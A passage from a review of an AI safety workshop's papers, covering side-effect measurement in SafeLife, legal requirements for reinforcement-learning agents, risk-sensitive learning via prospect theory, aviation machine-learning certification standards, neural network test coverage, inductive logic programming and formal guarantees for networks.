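In the poster paper *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) measured the side effects of ordinary agents that had no such penalty. SafeLife is based on the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell survives only with two or three. The agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. In this experiment its task was to build living patterns in marked places and then go to an exit. The grid also contained green cells, which the agent was supposed to leave alone, but its reward did not depend on them.

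Because damage can spread long after the agent has left, SafeLife runs the grid for 1,000 more steps and compares the result with that of a grid where the agent never existed. The score is based on how much the green cells in one version would have to be moved to match the other, relative to the number of green cells. It is 0 if the agent disturbs nothing and 1 if it destroys all the green cells, but it can exceed 1 if the agent causes green cells to multiply. In one example, the agent places a single cell next to a stable pattern, which then collapses. Four of the grid's seven green cells are lost, so the score is 4/7.

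Burden and colleagues tested two standard learning methods: deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value of each possible action, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. They gave every agent 13,000 tasks, 1,000 at each of 13 difficulty levels.

| Agent | Training steps | Tasks passed | Average reward (maximum 1) | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
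| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Random actions | none | 9.7% | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Burden and colleagues concluded that extra training made the agents much more capable but not correspondingly safer. The DQN results support this well. The PPO results support it less clearly, because between 5 and 10 million steps PPO's side effects fell by a quarter while its pass rate hardly changed. The agent with the lowest score, DQN after 5 million steps, did little damage partly because it did little overall. It failed 96% of its tasks and explored less of the grid than any other agent.

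On individual tasks, PPO agents caused few side effects when they earned either almost no reward or the maximum, and the most when they earned something in between. Burden and colleagues suggest that the agents with intermediate rewards only partly knew what to do, whereas an agent with no reward may have been stuck in a loop. The grids may also explain some of the pattern, because small grids with no green cells were easy to complete and impossible to damage.

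If half-understood tasks are the dangerous ones, an agent should be more careful when it is unsure. Burden later tested this idea in *How Sure to Be Safe?* (2022), using SafeLife again and a second simulated world with vases. The researchers gave existing agents a safety policy that took over whenever an agent's confidence fell below a threshold. This improved the available trade-offs between performance and side effects.

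### What the law would require of an agent

In the position paper *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, Ashton (2021) argued that obeying most laws requires more than standard reinforcement learning can provide. Laws might still seem a ready-made supplement to a reward function, because they already specify which effects people should avoid causing. Research on safe reinforcement learning had concentrated on rules about the current state, such as a speed limit. Ashton sorted laws into six types by what an agent would need to obey them.

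| Type of law | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Exceeding 30 mph in a town | Recognition of the current state |
| Forbidden state, if the agent caused it | A trading algorithm creating a disorderly market | A model of cause and effect |
| Forbidden course of action | Careless driving | Memory of its past actions |
| Forbidden course of action with a result | Causing death by careless driving | Memory, and often a causal model |
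| Steps towards a crime | Attempted murder | Predictions of what may follow |
| Acts with a forbidden purpose | Placing market orders in order to cancel them | All of these, and a definition of intent |

The need for memory conflicts with the usual mathematical framework, in which an agent chooses its action from the current state alone. Designers could add a marker to the state for each forbidden sequence, but Ashton points out that this becomes unwieldy when there are many laws. The need for predictions is a problem for "model-free" methods, which learn what to do without learning what will happen next. A court may ask whether the accused foresaw a result, but a model-free agent makes no explicit predictions.

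Ashton saw promise in "shields", separate programs that check each action against a formal statement of the rules before the agent carries it out. Shields work with many learning methods, but they take a lot of computation and can restrict exploration so much that the agent learns a poorer policy. Someone must also write the law in a form a computer can check, and Ashton knew of no formal language that could express intent. Laws can also conflict, so an agent may need to rank them for cases where it cannot obey them all.

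His argument about what an agent would need is persuasive, but he did not build or test one. He also cautions that he writes as a computer scientist, not a lawyer.

Later work has concentrated on the missing definition. Ashton drew on legal principles in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), partly so that developers would not impose their own idea of intent on the law. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal definition that meets several of his criteria. Under this definition, an agent can intend only results that its own model of the world links to its decision, and it can intend a result without achieving it. The definition covers only results that the agent wants, not side effects. If a robot broke a vase on its way to a goal, a court would have to use a weaker standard, such as recklessness or negligence.

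Model-free agents are still a hard case. The law excuses some behaviour that the accused was unaware of, and *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers whether the same reasoning implies that these agents cannot act intentionally. It finds that they have something like the intentions behind people's fast, automatic thinking, which psychologists call System 1.

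### Human-like attitudes to risk

A standard agent maximises its average reward, so a rare disaster has little effect on what it learns. People tend to give unlikely events more weight than their probability justifies, and to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes both tendencies mathematically. In *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) trained agents to weigh outcomes in the same way.

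In an invented example, a robot that takes a fast route has a 99% chance of earning 10 points and a 1% chance of a collision, which loses it 100. The average is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. A slow, safe route earns 8, so a robot that maximises the average takes the fast one. If it treated the chance of a collision as 5%, it would value the fast route at 4.5 and take the slow one.

In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) had shown how to optimise this kind of value, though not for deep neural networks. Markowitz and colleagues extended the method in two stages. They first trained a network in the usual way to maximise average reward, then retrained only its top layers to maximise the CPT value, which they estimated from the total rewards of many complete runs. To decide how to change the weights, they altered all of them slightly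 at random and measured the effect on the CPT value. This is much quicker than testing each weight separately, but the estimates are noisy.

*Deep CPT-RL* tested its agents in one environment, CrowdSim, in which a robot crosses a space full of moving people. The simulated people could not see the robot, so only the robot could avoid collisions, and any collision ended the run. According to the abstract, suitable settings made bad outcomes less frequent and only slightly worsened the best ones, compared with maximising average reward. The robot moved more deliberately and got further before a collision. Someone has to choose how averse to losses the agent should be, much as the designer of an impact regularizer has to choose λ.

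Two of the three researchers later tested a more general method with other colleagues in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner et al., 2023). The method ranks complete runs from worst to best and uses each run's rank to determine how much the agent learns from it. It doesn't need the random changes to the weights and can train a whole network from the start, though training takes about 13% longer than with PPO. They tested it in six environments from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles. Moderately pessimistic agents, which learned most from their worst runs, did best, with fewer accidents and more total reward than agents trained on the average. The benefit came mainly from attention to failure, and fully imitating human attitudes to risk was less effective than moderate pessimism.

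Other researchers have continued to work with CPT itself. *A Prospect-Theoretic Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2024) derives a direct way to calculate how an agent should change its policy. In simulations, the method worked better in large environments than methods based on random changes. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) used CPT to model the people around a robot instead of the robot. Robots often learn what people want by asking them to compare outcomes, and most methods assume that people weigh risks by simple averages. In preliminary experiments on robots moving among people, where collisions are rare but serious, a learner that used CPT recovered the preferences of risk-sensitive users much more accurately than one that assumed averages.

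## Testing methods, formal guarantees and industry standards

Before an aircraft can carry passengers, its maker has to convince a regulator that the software on board is safe. Engineers usually write down what the software must do, divide this into smaller requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and test the code against the requirements. This process does not work for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from weights learned in training, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The keynote was about this problem, and the second session and several posters dealt with possible alternatives to the usual process.

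### A standard for machine learning in aviation

*EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) presented the work of a joint committee of two industry standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. The committee, called WG-114 by EUROCAE and G-34 by SAE, began work in 2019 and had more than 500 members by the time of the workshop, including staff of the American and European aviation regulators. Its task was to write a standard that companies could follow to get approval for AI in aircraft and air traffic control.

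Gabreau and colleagues described four difficulties. People often use machine learning for tasks that are hard to specify, such as detecting pedestrians. The training data then serve as part of the specification, so engineers need to know whether the data are complete and representative. Robustness to unusual inputs and to changes in the training data is also hard to establish. Finally, networks are hard to explain because an explanation needs causes and networks learn correlations. Pilots and accident investigators also need different explanations.

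The committee decided to add a layer to the existing standards, which would still apply to the aircraft's systems as a whole and to ordinary software and hardware. For the new layer, the committee set out to list the errors that could enter at each stage of developing a model, work out the worst credible effect of each, and set an objective to prevent or detect the error. For example, wrong labels on some runway photos might cause a network to miss a runway, so an objective might require an independent check of the labels. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more objectives developers would have to meet.

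The work has taken much longer than Gabreau and colleagues expected.

| Document | Date planned in February 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of concerns | 2020 | Published April 2021 |
| Taxonomy of AI techniques | 2021 | Published December 2024 |
| Use cases | 2021 | Draft, due June 2027 |
| Standard, first issue | 2022 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| Standard, second issue | 2024 | To follow the first |

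EUROCAE's statement of concerns, *ER-022* (2021), explains why companies cannot rely on existing standards for AI. The standard being drafted is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, according to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee was then aiming for June 2026, while EUROCAE's earlier target was the end of 2025. The current target date is on the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

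The first issue will also be narrow, covering only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The model must stop learning before it is put into use. Aviation engineers grade functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety, and the first issue will not apply to functions above level C. SAE International and EUROCAE describe these limits as a safeguard against the uncertainties of a new technology. They left reinforcement learning, the subject of much of the workshop's last session, for the second issue.

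EASA, the European aviation regulator, has proposed a third issue of its AI guidance, which extends it to reinforcement learning and systems based on explicit rules. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

Mattioli and Gelin's invited talk covered the tools companies would need, which they called an urgent challenge for industry. The French programme behind the talk, Confiance.ai, is led by the technology research institute SystemX and develops methods and software for building trustworthy AI. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, its projects include verifying and qualifying AI systems, and its results are meant to inform future standards through a partnership with EUROCAE, especially on methodology and measuring performance. The proceedings contain no paper on the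 talk, so it is hard to say which tools the speakers recommended.

### Test coverage for neural networks

Coverage is the share of a program that runs during testing. If the tests run every line of a ten-line program except the one that sounds an alarm below 500 feet, coverage is 90%. The gap means that either the testers missed a case, the requirements omit the alarm, or the alarm should not be in the program.

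Researchers have adapted this idea to neural networks by counting neurons, the small units that make up a network. *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes neuron coverage as the proportion of neurons that the tests activate. In a network with ten neurons, a photo of a car might activate neurons 1 to 6 and a photo of a bicycle neurons 4 to 9. Coverage is again 90%, but nobody can tell from neuron 10 what kind of photo is missing. A third photo might activate it and bring coverage to 100%, but the network could still fail to recognise cyclists at dusk.

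Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, identified four conditions that make coverage informative for ordinary software: the requirements are complete, engineers can break them down until they can code against them directly, behaviour is closely linked to code structure, and coverage is practical to measure. They concluded that none of these conditions holds for neural networks. More elaborate measures, based on combinations of neurons or one layer's influence on the next, do not change this.

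They still thought coverage worth measuring for other purposes. Engineers could use it to:

- decide whether more training data would help;
- compare the training data with the data used for verification;
- generate new training inputs;
- choose between networks that perform equally well;
- notice unusual patterns of activation while a system is running.

Monitoring is a safer use of coverage than choosing between networks, because it only requires that unusual inputs activate unusual sets of neurons. Choosing the better-covered of two networks assumes that coverage indicates quality, which is doubtful. Tappler and Lorber note in *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* that recent studies found that increasing neuron coverage does not necessarily help and might even do harm.

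Testing a network against its requirements may be more promising, at least where people can state them. Mozumder (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, generated test inputs that match a requirement's conditions, and found them realistic, diverse and effective at revealing faults. This helps with the requirements people have thought of, but it cannot show that none are missing.

### Learning rules instead of weights

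*Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) considers whether inductive logic programming (ILP) might be safer than neural networks. ILP is a kind of machine learning that learns a set of logical rules from examples (Cropper and Dumančić, *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, 2022).

A warehouse robot, for example, might have to learn when to stop. Its engineers supply background knowledge (adults and children are people), some cases where it should stop (a child nearby, an adult nearby) and some where it does not need to (a box nearby, an adult far away). The learning algorithm looks for rules that fit all the cases and might find "stop if a person is near".

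An engineer can now prove by contradiction that the robot will stop for children. The engineer assumes that a child is near and the robot does not stop. A child is a person, so by the rule the robot stops, which contradicts the assumption. The proof covers every such case, including untested ones.

Leech and colleagues compared the two approaches on six properties.

| Property | ILP | Neural networks |
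|---|---|---|
| Building in a requirement | Add it to the background knowledge | Mostly a penalty during training, which the network may not fully obey |
| Robustness to changed inputs | Unaffected by renaming or duplicates, but one reversed example can change all the rules | Often unaffected by small changes, but vulnerable to adversarial ones |
| Control over how it generalises | Limits on the length and form of rules | Choice of architecture, with the rest poorly understood |
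| Verification | Often easy in practice | Complete methods handle thousands of neurons, approximate ones about 100,000 |
| Changing the finished model | Add or remove a rule | Little control over what else changes |
| Transparency | People can read the rules | Needs separate explanation methods |

The comparison of robustness is uneven because, for ILP, Leech and colleagues mainly considered changes to the training examples, whereas adversarial inputs threaten a network that has already been trained. ILP's other advantages also depend on the version used. Systems that tolerate errors in their examples may not satisfy every requirement expressed through those examples, and some probabilistic systems can contradict the background knowledge.

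ILP's most serious limitation is that it needs data already in symbolic form. In the warehouse, a neural network would probably have to turn the camera image into symbols such as "child" and "near". The proof would then cover only the children whom the network recognises. Leech and colleagues acknowledge that existing combinations of ILP and neural networks tend to lose the safety properties that make ILP attractive. They also found ILP far behind in performance, though they note that it had only about 130 listed researchers worldwide, compared with about 420 at a single deep learning laboratory.

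They suggest using ILP more modestly, to write specifications. People who cannot define safe behaviour can often give examples of it. ILP could turn these examples into rules for people to check and correct, and another learning system could then use the rules.

### When a car should hand over control

A car's software could also use explicit knowledge to determine when not to rely on a network. *A Hybrid-AI Approach for Competence Assessment of Automated Driving Functions* (Paardekooper, Comi and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a network that predicts whether another vehicle is about to cut in ahead of the car. The system assesses whether the network is competent to make a prediction, whereas the crash prediction monitor assesses a proposed action.

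The data-driven part compares what the car observes, such as another vehicle's acceleration, with the values in the training data. An observation that was rare in training makes the prediction more doubtful. The knowledge-based part is a graph that represents vehicles, lanes and the relations between them. It uses rules based on expert knowledge to assign each of them a level of importance and a level of doubt. Uncertainty about a truck beside the car should count for more than uncertainty about a distant one.

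The system computes a competence score as a weighted average of doubt and importance, and extends the recent trend to forecast the score two seconds ahead. If it falls below a threshold, the car should hand over control to the driver or a safety system. Two seconds is short notice for a driver who has stopped paying attention, so the forecast is probably more useful to an automatic system.

Paardekooper and colleagues tried the method on two traffic scenarios. One was well within the range of the training data. The other included a motorcycle, which never appeared in the training data, and the system detected that the network could not make a reliable prediction.

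The experts' knowledge can also make the system less cautious. In an example from the talk by Comi, Grappiolo and colleagues (2021), the unfamiliar data alone would have made the car hand over control, but reasoning about the scene raised the competence score. This could prevent needless handovers, but it is dangerous if the experts' rules are wrong, and two scenarios are far too few to tell how often that would happen. The researchers planned to test more situations and move from simulation to real-life data.

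Paardekooper and other colleagues have since studied networks that plan a car's path. In *What Did I Learn?* (2025), Braat, Buermann and colleagues describe a way to recognise situations for which a planner has had too little training. They reason that a planner's performance depends on how closely its training data match the task, so engineers need to know what the data contain.

### Two guarantees and their conditions

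*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) showed how to train a neural network that never underestimates the quantity it approximates. A small network could replace some calculations that are too demanding for an aircraft's computer, but underestimating certain quantities is dangerous, whereas overestimating them is only inefficient.

The guarantee requires the true function to be monotonic, meaning that it never decreases as its inputs increase, and the network must have the same property. Suppose an aircraft's braking distance rises from 900 metres at a speed of 60 metres per second to 1,050 metres at 65. The training has to make the network give at least 1,050 at a speed of 60. Between 60 and 65 the network's answer cannot fall below 1,050 and the true distance cannot rise above it, so the network never underestimates. In symbols, for any speed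 x between two neighbouring points a and b,

network(x) ≥ network(a) ≥ f(b) ≥ f(x)

where f is the true function. If this holds for every pair of neighbouring points, it holds for the whole range. More closely spaced points make the estimate less wasteful, but their number grows quickly when the function has several inputs.

The researchers tested the method on artificial functions and on real data from the avionics industry. They expected an ordinary network to fit the true function more closely, but that network did not always overestimate it. Their own network stores 64d + 16,705 numbers for a function with d inputs (16,833 for two inputs) and could run on board, unlike the original function.

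The other poster with a guarantee was *Classification Confidence Scores with Point-wise Guarantees*, by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, Shai Ben-David and Tosca Lechner. A point-wise guarantee applies to each individual input, which is much stronger than the calibration that Schwaiger and colleagues measured in object detectors. Suppose a network is always right on daytime images and right half the time on night images, and 80% of its images are from the daytime. A confidence of 90% on every image would match the network's average accuracy but would be far too high at night.

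No finite set of examples can justify such a guarantee without an assumption about how labels vary between inputs. One such assumption is that similar inputs have similar chances of carrying a given label. Suppose 950 of 1,000 independent training examples close to a new image show a pedestrian, and the chance of a pedestrian differs by at most 2 percentage points within that neighbourhood. Standard statistics then give, with 95% confidence, a chance of at least about 89% that the new image shows one too. The guarantee depends on the 2-point limit, which needs separate justification.

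The remaining posters were mostly about the engineering process. Franz Wotawa examined how far existing testing methods could verify AI-based software, and Vaclav Divis and Marek Hruz presented "neural criticality" as a way to validate image-processing networks. Ernest Wozniak, Henrik Putzer and Carmen Carlan proposed a blueprint for developing deep networks. Christopher Harper and Praminda Caleb-Solly worked on describing an autonomous system's surroundings systematically to help find hazards. Vibhu Gautam and colleagues studied how self-driving cars should make decisions under uncertainty. Ville Vakkuri and colleagues called for a maturity model for AI ethics, a scale for organisations to assess their own practices.

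### What a certifier could conclude

If a company follows a standard such as ED-324, a certifier can conclude that its developers looked for known kinds of error and kept records that others can check. Compliance does not establish how often the finished network will be wrong. SAE International and EUROCAE judge the safety of machine learning largely by its performance against agreed thresholds, so the process still depends on test results.

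If a system runs for n independent hours of testing without failing, a certifier can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/n times per hour. Aviation safety rules commonly allow a failure with major consequences, associated with level C, once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous running. For a catastrophic failure, the usual limit is one in a billion hours, which would take about three billion hours of testing. Even then, the conclusion applies only to conditions like those in the tests. The crash prediction monitor, for example, performed poorly in rain.

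A proof can cover conditions that nobody has tested. Julian (2019) argues in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that simulations cannot guarantee safety because they include only a finite number of encounters between aircraft. He calculated limits on a network's outputs and used them to determine every way an encounter could end. This proved that networks advising either horizontal or vertical manoeuvres were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed bounds. When he relaxed the bounds, he found potentially unsafe encounters. Certifiers who accept such a proof therefore still need evidence, from flight data or tests, that real aircraft stay within those bounds.
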